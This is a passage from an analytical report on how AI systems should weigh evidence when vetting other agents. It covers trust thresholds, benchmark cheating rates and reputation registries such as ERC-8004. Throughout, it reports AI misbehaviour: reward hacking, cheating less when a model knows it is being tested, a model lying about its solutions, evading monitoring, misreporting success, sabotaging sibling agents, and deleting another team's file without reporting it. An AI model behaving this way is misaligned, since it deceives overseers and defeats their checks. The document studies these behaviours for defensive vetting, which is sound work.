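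In medicine, a tuned model leaned the other way. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* ran its test of good and bad news on Qwen3-8B, which revised its estimates of a patient's risk more after bad news. The model also moved in the wrong direction, or not at all, more often after good news: in 8–13% of cases, compared with under 3% after bad news. (In *AMEL*, too, a history of negative verdicts had the larger effect, though the evidence there was weaker.)

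If preference training made models generally more receptive to good news, Qwen3-8B should have shown the opposite pattern. Such training may instead teach models to be cautious about medical risks and kind about people, so its effect would depend on the subject. We can't tell whether this is true from this experiment, because the researchers didn't test a base version of the model.

### How far RLHF is to blame

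The evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy is strong, because there is a mechanism and an experiment in which the reward predicted the change in behaviour. The evidence that it makes models more susceptible to cues in general is weaker, since in OLMo that susceptibility came mostly from instruction tuning. RLHF may also make models more charitable towards third parties, but this has not been established. The one direct comparison of leniency in evaluation found no difference between the base and tuned versions of a model family, though that family's base models may not be a clean baseline.

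Evidence of leniency in base models doesn't rule out a contribution from RLHF. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of behaviour that the starting model already shows. A model could learn to give charitable verdicts in pretraining, and RLHF could then make them more common where raters or reward models favour them.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for sycophantic answers, just large enough to stop training from making them more common than in the starting model. A similar penalty on unwarranted charity would need a reliable way to recognise it during training. Even then, it would only keep such charity at the starting model's level, so a model like Qwen3.5 would still approve four in five weak proposals.

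A better test would give the same agents' records to each released version of a model such as OLMo and fit prior trust, w+ and w− before and after preference training.

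## When bad evidence should count for more

A judge can have two good reasons to be hard on an agent that has lied. The lie may be strong evidence that the agent is untrustworthy, and trusting an untrustworthy agent may do a lot of damage. People often confuse these reasons. The strength of the evidence should change how much the judge trusts the agent. The possible damage isn't evidence about the agent's character, so it should change only how much trust the judge requires before relying on the agent.

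### From trust to a decision

Let *p* be the probability that an agent is trustworthy. Let *A* be the cost of accepting an untrustworthy agent, and *R* the cost of rejecting a trustworthy one. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is cheaper when:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If both mistakes cost the same, the judge should accept any agent it considers more likely trustworthy than not. But suppose a shop would lose £900 by letting an untrustworthy agent handle refunds, and £100 by turning a trustworthy one away. The judge should then accept only an agent it considers at least 90% likely to be trustworthy, and it puts the refund agent with one lie and eleven honest acts at 48%. The same agent might still be good enough to draft replies that an employee reads before sending. If wrongly accepting the agent for that job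 costs £20 and wrongly rejecting it costs £80, the threshold is 20%, so the judge can accept the agent without changing its 48% estimate.

The judge should accept when the odds that the agent is trustworthy exceed *A*/*R*, which is 9 to 1 for handling refunds. A lie with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 divides the agent's odds by ten, so it has the same effect on a single decision as a tenfold rise in *A*/*R*.

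### Counting caution twice

Some judges might give lies extra weight because the stakes are high, and then apply a high threshold for the same reason. With the 98% and 80% rates from the refund example and a threshold of 90%, an agent that has lied once needs 23 honest acts to be accepted. A judge with a w− of 2 would require 34. It would reject an agent with one lie and 33 honest acts, although the correct probability that the agent is trustworthy is about 99%. The judge is treating a wrong acceptance as 90 times as bad as a wrong rejection, when it is nine times as bad.

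This differs from a stricter threshold because the distortion grows with every lie. The judge acts on the correct cost ratio of 9 for an agent with no lies, but as if the ratio were 900 for an agent with two. The distorted belief also affects low-stakes decisions. A w− of 2 lowers trust in the refund agent from 48% to 9%, so the judge wouldn't even let it draft replies.

### Which agents the judge is telling apart

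The correct asymmetry also depends on which kinds of agent the judge has to distinguish. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives realistic rates for an example. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for several other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

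Suppose a judge knows that an unnamed agent has one of two cheating rates, but not which. Here "trust" means the probability that the agent has the lower rate. If the runs are independent, the number of clean runs needed to offset one cheat is:

log(higher rate / lower rate) / log((1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate))

The last column below rounds this up to whole runs.

| Rates the judge is telling apart | Trust after one cheat, from 50% | Trust after one clean run, from 50% | Clean runs to offset one cheat |
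|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% and 4.1% | 16% | 51% | 49 |
| 0.8% and 8.0% | 9% | 52% | 31 |
| 0.8% and 62.8% | 1% | 73% | 5 |
| 50.9% and 62.8% | 45% | 57% | 1 |

A single cheat is much stronger evidence against an agent if untrustworthy agents cheat 62.8% of the time than if they cheat 4.1% of the time. But far fewer clean runs are needed to offset that cheat, because an agent that cheats 62.8% of the time would rarely produce even a few clean runs in a row. When both of the agents being compared cheat more than half the time, a clean run is slightly stronger evidence than a cheat, so good evidence should count for more.

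The asymmetry therefore depends on more than the likelihood ratio of the bad act. When the rates of cheating are 0.8% and 8.0%, a cheat has a ratio of 0.1, the same as a lie in the refund example. But 12 honest acts are enough to offset the lie, because each one is more informative than a single instance of not cheating.

A real judge usually considers more than two possibilities. Suppose it starts out thinking that cheating rates of 0.8%, 4.1% and 62.8% are equally likely, then sees one cheat and ten clean runs. It should now assign a probability of 21% to the 0.8% rate, 78% to the 4.1% rate and only 0.1% to the 62.8% rate. The record is strong evidence that the agent isn't a habitual cheat, but it is far too short to show that the agent is among the most honest.

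Whether the judge needs to settle that finer question depends on how much a wrong choice would cost. If each cheat does £100 of damage, choosing an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs over one that cheats in 0.8% costs an extra £3.30 per run on average, while choosing one that cheats in 62.8% costs an extra £62. A mistake therefore costs less in the comparison where it takes more clean runs to offset a cheat.

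These figures depend heavily on assuming that runs are independent. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and an agent's behaviour in one repeat is probably strong evidence of its behaviour in the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes quick tests on a different benchmark, in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall but almost never outside two environments. If an agent either always or never cheats in a given environment, 49 clean runs there provide no more evidence than one. By the same reasoning, five cheats in one environment would count as one.

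The rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If we keep the other agent's rate at 0.8%, the number of clean runs needed to offset a cheat could be anywhere from 32 to 101. Rates in real use may also differ. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of them. If most working agents misbehave at rates like these, a judge will usually have to tell apart agents that are all fairly well behaved, which is harder.

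### Agents that behave well in order to be trusted

Good behaviour is weak evidence when an untrustworthy agent has a reason to fake it. An agent that cares only about its own gains might expect to gain another £1,000 in the future if people keep trusting it. If cheating carries a 50% chance of losing all of that, the agent will cheat only when the immediate gain exceeds £500. It could handle a thousand £10 refunds honestly and then steal £600. Its record on small refunds would be identical to an honest agent's, so that record shouldn't raise the judge's trust.

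Some current models behave better when they have reason to think someone is testing them. In peralice's main experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the sentence may have reminded the model of the rules instead of prompting it to behave well for the test. Either way, a clean run after such a sentence is weaker evidence of how the model behaves without one.

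A clean run is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when the agent has been told about the test. Suppose that a trustworthy agent would cheat in 1% of runs whether or not it knew about the test, and that an untrustworthy agent would behave like Fable 5.2 in this environment. Without the announcement, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of trustworthiness, and nine clean runs offset one cheat. With the announcement, the ratio is 1.06, and offsetting one cheat takes 32 clean runs. Ten clean runs in an announced test should therefore raise a judge's trust from 50% to 65%, but a judge that wrongly assumed the agent didn't know about the test would raise it to 98%.

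Cheating is also weaker evidence in the announced test (a ratio of 0.14 instead of 0.03), because an untrustworthy agent cheats less often when it knows it is being tested. If it could imitate an honest agent perfectly, including the occasional lapses, neither good nor bad acts in the test would help the judge tell the two apart. The judge would need evidence from situations where the agent doesn't expect anyone to check, or where it has more to gain by cheating than by keeping its reputation.

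Judges often can't calculate this discount because they don't know how much an agent's behaviour depends on being watched. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked the model's awareness of a possible test to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

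Explicit warnings can also make good behaviour weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no instruction against cheating, and in 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. A judge that sees only runs with the strict prompt should therefore be cautious about trusting the same agents without it. Four models, however, cheated more after receiving a warning.

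### Errors in the record

A bad entry in a log may be a mistake, and a clean entry may be a cheat that nobody noticed. The first kind of error reduces how much more a bad entry should count than a clean one, and the second increases it. The table gives the number of clean entries needed to offset one recorded cheat, again assuming independent runs.

| Quality of the record | Telling apart 0.8% and 4.1% | Telling apart 0.8% and 62.8% |
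|---|---|---|
| No errors | 49 | 5 |
| 1% of clean runs wrongly marked as cheats | 31 | 4 |
| 5% of clean runs wrongly marked as cheats | 13 | 3 |
| Half of all cheats missed | 98 | 12 |

False alarms matter most when the better agent hardly ever cheats. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the log wrongly records cheating in 1% of the clean runs, more than half of the recorded cheats are mistakes. A judge should therefore be fairly forgiving of a single bad entry but much less forgiving of several, provided the mistakes are independent. Missed cheats make clean entries less informative, so a recorded cheat should count for more relative to a clean entry.

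Published audits of AI agents seem to miss cheats more often than they report false ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute repeatedly adjusted its automated monitor to reduce false alarms, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every successful cheat it reported, but warns that its software may have missed others. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs without a warning, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit of the same benchmark. The models and conditions weren't identical, so missed cheats may explain only part of that gap.

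Automated judges do better when the misconduct is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks, but many cases are less clear. In one example from Gray Swan's tests, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A careless agent might do the same, so the incident could be evidence about the agent's ability as well as its integrity.

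A judge should investigate a possible mistake before accepting it as an excuse. When peralice first skimmed the few Fable 5.2 runs that the grading software had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the software look faulty. Closer inspection showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. When the explanation comes from the agent under suspicion, a judge that gives the agent the benefit of the doubt may discard the best evidence available.

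### Whether models buy the right amount of protection

To choose well, a model must form the right belief and then apply the right threshold. Chu and Huang built a benchmark of 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about an imperfect partner. The prompts state the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. The partners' failures mostly concern reliability, so the results are more relevant to how models act on evidence than to how they judge honesty.

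In one scenario, a partner is either good at a type of job, with a 90% chance of success, or weak at it, with a 30% chance. The model starts with a 70% probability that the partner is good. One success raises this to 87.5%, and one failure lowers it to 25%. A software update may then change the partner's ability before the final job, which moves the 87.5% to 72.5% and the 25% to 35%. The model can delegate the final job and lose 12 units if the partner fails, or pay 3.5 units for a backup that always works. Delegating has the lower expected loss if the probability that the partner is good exceeds 68%, so the model should delegate after a success and buy the backup after a failure.

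Chu and Huang also gave each of seven models 36 pairs of histories, with the two in each pair differing in the partner's record or in how that record came about. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their choice in all 31 pairs and kept it in the other five, but they didn't always make the best choice for both histories. In the contract scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the evidence in the right direction but still chose wrongly at least once. Gemini and Sonnet bought too much protection there after both success and failure.

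Many models also paid for tests they didn't need. A test is worth buying only if some result would change the decision. If the refund agent needs 90% trust and has 48%, a test that could raise its trust only to 53% is worthless even if it is free. In 74 scenarios, models could pay to test one of two contributors before starting work. Testing wasted money in 32 of these, and in 17 of those 32, no available test could have improved a later decision.

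| Model | Pairs with both choices best (of 36) | Needless tests (of 32) | Tests when none could help (of 17) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 29 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 29 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

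Some needless tests provided useful information, but not enough to justify their price. In one scenario about an archive, six of the seven models paid 0.30 units for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average. More checking doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, as in Chen's escape game, where excessive checking used up models' coins. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the archive test and made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so the errors aren't an inherent limitation of language models.

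The weaker models weren't always too cautious. Haiku skipped eight tests that were worth buying, and both Haiku and Sonnet neglected what they could learn by working with a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more at once but revealed something useful for later. Haiku took the immediate saving in all 15 and Sonnet in 14, while Sol never did. In one of these scenarios, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes cost 1.837 units at first, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser, but it didn't show whether that adviser's route had worked. Over all three stages, reserving both at the start cost 9.28 units on average, compared with 8.68 for relying on the one adviser. The simple threshold formula leaves out the benefit of learning, so it can be worth accepting an agent slightly below the threshold when doing so provides evidence that rejecting it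 wouldn't.

To find out whether mistaken beliefs caused the errors, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probabilities an ideal Bayesian would hold. If beliefs were the only problem, this should have removed nearly all the errors. In decisions with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each model answered only once under each condition. Even Sol, which got all 70 decisions right without the probabilities, got one wrong with them.

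## What this means for automated vetting of agents

Chu and Huang gave each model the probabilities and costs it needed to make a good decision. A system that hires unfamiliar agents has to estimate these itself, usually from records that other people or agents have written. Its decisions can therefore be wrong because it misjudges the records or because the records themselves are flawed.

### How systems vet agents now

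An agent looking for help can search a public registry, rely on a score that a platform has calculated, or read another agent's record and judge for itself. One prominent registry is ERC-8004, a standard that went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent identifier and a link to a file describing its services. Its reputation registry lets clients publish ratings. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had not launched by mid-May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. More conventional shops also collect ratings, such as AWS Marketplace, where customers rate agents much as they rate other products (*MiniRep*, 2026).

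When a model reads the record itself, it may get little information. In an experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose which of two peers should answer an arithmetic question. It was given the number of questions each peer had received, the number answered correctly, and the success rate. These figures are enough when all the questions are alike, but they would not show differences in difficulty.

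*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from trust, which is a private judgement that the delegator makes in a particular context. A delegator may still not trust an agent with an excellent reputation to do a high-stakes job. People who read the same record may have different priors and different amounts to lose, so no registry can publish a single trust score that suits everyone.

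Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This should not work, because success on an easy task has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose skilled agents complete an easy task 99.5% of the time and unskilled agents 99%. A hundred successes in a row should then raise a judge's confidence that the agent is skilled from 50% to only 62%. One success on the hard problem from earlier, which skilled agents solve 60% of the time and unskilled agents 5%, should raise it from 50% to 92%. A judge that only counted successes would prefer the agent with the hundred easy tasks.

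### What the ERC-8004 ratings are worth

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every agent registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings in total. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

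| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with no evidence of a real interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but the protocol neither requires nor checks either. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach anything. On Base, though, 93.8% of reviewers had not made the kind of payment that a customer using the usual currency would make, and those reviewers wrote 94.9% of the ratings.

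The registry's summary function takes a plain average of the ratings selected by whoever is asking. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target *t*:

rating needed = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The registry accepts ratings as large as 10^38, positive or negative, so a single negative rating can nearly always offset all of an agent's earlier positive ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

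Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but scores would still be unreliable. Among ratings that appeared to use such a scale, one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent's average to 90 or more, and five would do the same for 68–88% of agents. On Base, one rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against averaging unfiltered ratings and expect others to build systems that assess reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that such systems did not yet exist.

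False ratings can also hurt a good agent. Suppose ten clients give an agent an average of 95, and a rival then rates it 0. The average falls to 86.4, and it takes four perfect ratings to return to 90. This resembles the negativity effect, but it happens only because a score of 95 can fall much further than it can rise. Tomašev and colleagues propose revoking an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly drops, which a rival could exploit if ratings were this easy to submit. False claims can also do harm outside rating systems. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, found that a supplier's false statement about a competitor could lead agents to reject the better product, even when the statement was labeled with its source.

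The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source, but one exchange or company could fund many independent users. The largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

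### Why a record full of praise reveals so little

Ratings on all three blockchains cluster near the top of the scale. If most lies go unrecorded, a judge that treats the record as complete will be too trusting even if it weighs every entry correctly.

Suppose that trustworthy agents are honest 98% of the time and untrustworthy ones 80%, as before, but that clients notice only one lie in ten and record every other interaction as good service. A good entry then appears 99.8% of the time for trustworthy agents and 98% for untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.018. Twelve good entries should raise a judge's trust from 50% to 55%, whereas twelve acts known to be honest would raise it to 92%. A recorded lie still has a ratio of 0.1, so it would take 127 good entries to offset one. Almost all the useful information in such a record comes from complaints, so a system that discourages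 them loses that information.

If untrustworthy agents buy more praise than trustworthy ones, an enthusiastic rating with no proof of a transaction should slightly lower a judge's trust in the agent.

Trust can also stop bad evidence from being collected. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with high reputations more freedom and less supervision, which saves money. But if nobody checks a trusted agent's work, its record will stay clean whatever it does. Denrell described the opposite problem in people, who avoid those they dislike and so never see evidence that might improve their opinion. Checking a random sample of every agent's work would still uncover some of the bad evidence.

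### A lenient judge and a suspicious one

Now suppose the record is accurate and complete. The refund agent, with eleven honest acts and one lie, applies for a job in a marketplace where 95% of agents are trustworthy. The job requires 97% trust. An ideal judge adds up the log-odds:

2.94 (prior) + 2.23 (eleven honest acts) − 2.30 (one lie) = 2.87

That is a probability of 94.7%, so the judge rejects the agent. A lenient judge with a w− of 0.5 subtracts only 1.15 for the lie, reaches 4.02, or 98.2%, and accepts the agent. A judge with correct weights would make the same mistake if it assumed an innocent motive and gave the lie a likelihood ratio of 0.32 instead of 0.1. If the job required only 90% trust, the first judge and the lenient one would both accept the agent, and the bias would do no harm.

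To see what such errors cost, suppose 1,000 agents apply for this job, 950 of them trustworthy and 50 not. Each has twelve recorded acts. A bar of 97% is right if wrongly accepting an agent costs £970 and wrongly rejecting one costs £30. The ideal judge accepts only agents with no recorded lies, while the lenient judge also accepts those with one. A third, suspicious judge weighs evidence correctly but starts by giving each agent only a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Twelve honest acts raise that to 92%, which is still below the bar, so this judge rejects everyone.

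| Judge | Untrustworthy agents accepted | Trustworthy agents rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 205 | £9,500 |
| Lenient (w− of 0.5) | 14 | 22 | £14,000 |
| Suspicious (prior trust of 50%) | 0 | 950 | £28,500 |

The lenient judge lets in four times as many untrustworthy agents as the ideal judge does. The suspicious judge lets in none, but its total losses are twice the lenient judge's because it turns away so many trustworthy agents. If half the agents in the marketplace really were untrustworthy, the suspicious judge would be the ideal judge.

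Current models make both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable, so it could find the liar only by noticing contradictions between the reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

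In another of Anthropic's tests, groups did badly if they gave too little weight to information from a single agent. Four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each of the facts needed to identify the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. A single agent that knew all the facts was nearly always right. Distrust explains only part of the groups' errors, because some agents never mentioned what they knew.

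The clearest case of excessive suspicion came from three copies of a model that had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. The interference was weak evidence of bad intent, because an honest colleague with different instructions would also have interfered. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs eventually ended in a truce.

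Sarker and colleagues also found that a judge can mistake a tough negotiator for a dishonest one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the other parties with a fixed rubric, it ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most were on proposals from honest parties that bargained hard.

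Anthropic points out that raising or lowering a model's general level of trust would fix one kind of mistake but make the other worse. In the formula, this shifts the prior for every agent, whereas correcting a low w− only affects agents that have done something wrong.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat other agents by default as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith. Anthropic also asks it to stay suitably guarded, update its view of other agents based on their conduct, and refuse to join in wrongdoing. This is one developer's stated policy, and it doesn't specify how much a single lie should lower Claude's trust.

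### Improving the judge

A system could ask the model how likely each act would be from a trustworthy and from an untrustworthy agent, then have a program calculate the verdict from the answers. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on forecasting and research questions. In separate calls, a model rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported each possible answer. A program turned these ratings into likelihoods and combined them with a prior. It kept only one item of evidence from each source, so that repetition didn't count as confirmation. The forecasts were better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than those the same models made when they read all the evidence at once.

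Chen and colleagues did not test the method on judging agents, but it would suit vetting well. An auditor could see that a lie had lowered the log-odds by 1.15 when it should have lowered them by 2.30, or could remove one entry and recalculate. The method wouldn't correct a model that mistakes lies for accidents, though, because the program would use whatever likelihood the model gave. The model could also miss a good excuse recorded elsewhere, because it would judge each act in isolation.

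Vetting systems should also assess each agent in a new conversation, since Temkit found that earlier verdicts can shift later ones. This is easy to do, but nobody appears to have measured how much it improves vetting.

Sarker and colleagues ran the closest test of calculating trust outside the model. In their main setting, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to compare three methods. The table shows how often honest agents trusted the saboteur less than they trusted any other party.

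| How the agents formed trust scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose its own criteria | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |
| The model applied a fixed rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| The model counted good and bad acts, and a program calculated trust | 89.5–95.4% (both models) | 89.5–95.4% (both models) |

The program came second for both models, but it was the only method that never did badly, so it is a sensible choice when nobody knows which method suits a particular model. However, it gave good and bad acts equal weight, and a version that weights them by their likelihood ratios has not been tested. Agents can also disregard accurate scores. When one of Gemini's agents cast the deciding vote against a deal that suited every honest party, it ignored or set aside its trust scores 74–94% of the time, compared with 10–16% for Grok. A system might therefore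 also need a fixed rule to turn the score into a decision.

Automated vetting can also leave some disputes undecided. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a program for handling contradictory facts that agents write to a shared memory. It scores each claim by its recency, its evidence and the agent's record in that field, ignoring the agent's stated confidence, and keeps both versions if the scores are close. On a synthetic test, it wrongly replaced a fact in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for keeping the latest version. But it decided only 58% of cases, compared with 97% for keeping the latest version. When the researchers gave every agent the same neutral trust score, the program decided only 33% of cases and its error rate rose to 15.5%, so the track records helped.

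For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues use a cautious estimate of an agent's success rate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. After *n* successes and no failures, the estimate is *n* / (*n* + 3.84), so a short perfect record scores lower than a long one (44% after three successes, 96% after a hundred). But an agent's success rate is different from the probability that the agent is trustworthy. The refund agent, which was honest in eleven of twelve acts, would score 65% no matter how often the judge believed untrustworthy agents lie.

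### Separate scores for integrity and ability

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to rigorously checked outcomes. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. A second has completed only 50, with an 88% success rate, but has also done 30 security audits, 85% of which satisfied expert reviewers. If a client needs an audit of software that controls $10 million, a single overall score would probably favour the first agent, while separate records would favour the second.

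This is a proposal that Chishti and colleagues have not tested, and it separates kinds of ability, not ability from integrity. Skill at debugging may reveal little about skill at auditing, but an agent that lies about its debugging results may well lie about an audit. A vetting system should therefore keep ability scores separate for each type of work and let evidence about integrity count more widely. (It shouldn't always count fully, because some models seem to cheat only in particular environments.)

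Asking a model to score an agent's honesty and the quality of its work separately may not be enough to stop one judgment from influencing the other. In *LH-DECEPTION*, the supervisor scored its trust in the workers' honesty and its satisfaction with their work separately, but the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. A vetting system could ask for the scores in separate conversations and hide the quality of the work from the model that judges honesty, but it is unknown whether this would help.

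### Testing the judge and auditing the record

Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on invented records with known right answers. Anthropic's lying-scout test and Sarker and colleagues' saboteur test are of this kind, and both found large differences between models. Neither tests how a judge evaluates a finished record, which a developer could do with pairs of records that differ in a single act.

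Suppose one agent's record has twelve honest acts and another's has eleven honest acts and a lie. Starting from 95% trust, an ideal judge puts the probability that each agent is trustworthy at 99.5% and 94.7%, while a lenient judge that gives bad evidence half weight (w− = 0.5) puts it at 99.5% and 98.2%. The difference between the judges looks small in percentages but is clearer in log-odds, where replacing an honest act with a lie should lower the score by 2.51 and the lenient judge lowers it by only 1.35. The test should also include trustworthy agents with suspicious-looking records, such as tough negotiators, or a judge that rates every agent as untrustworthy will score well.

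The recorded outcomes need checking too. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-examined 84 passes on a benchmark of long professional tasks. To count as trusted, a pass had to meet four conditions:

- The benchmark's own grader gave the same result when the researchers ran it again.
- The answer came from work that they could trace in the agent's log.
- The agent had made no serious false claim about what it had done.
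- Five repeat runs all had the same outcome (pass, partial or fail).

Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four criteria. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and the rest failed mainly because their results were unstable.

The other passes weren't all dishonest. An unstable result is mainly evidence about ability, and a pass also failed the audit if the researchers couldn't rerun the grader. But an ordinary success count would treat a pass with no traceable work behind it as a good act, when it may be evidence of cheating. In Sediqin and colleagues' audit, models only labelled the evidence, and fixed rules determined the verdict. A model could find that an agent had faked an answer only by a majority of three votes, so the audit probably missed some cheating. The audit also needs detailed logs and a grader, and almost none of the ERC-8004 ratings even link to a task.

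For the registry, Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real interaction, limiting each reviewer's influence, and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme ratings. They haven't tested these changes. A median would make scores much harder to manipulate, but it would also discard the most useful evidence. If an agent cheats one client in five, and those clients rate it 0 while the rest rate it 100, its median rating is still 100. Requiring proof of an interaction avoids this problem because it excludes many false complaints and keeps the real ones.

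A system can also limit the damage from trusting the wrong agent. In Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve, each participant extends a fixed amount of credit to agents it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of credit links the payer to the recipient. An attacker can create any number of fake agents, but together they can't receive more than the credit honest participants have extended to the attacker's group. In tests with up to 10,000 fake agents, losses stayed within that limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

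Limiting losses lowers the trust a job requires. If a limit reduced the cost of wrongly accepting an agent from £970 to £100, and wrongly rejecting one still cost £30, the required trust would fall from 97% to 77%. The ideal judge and the lenient judge would then both accept the refund agent, so the lenient judge's mistake about the lie would not change the decision.
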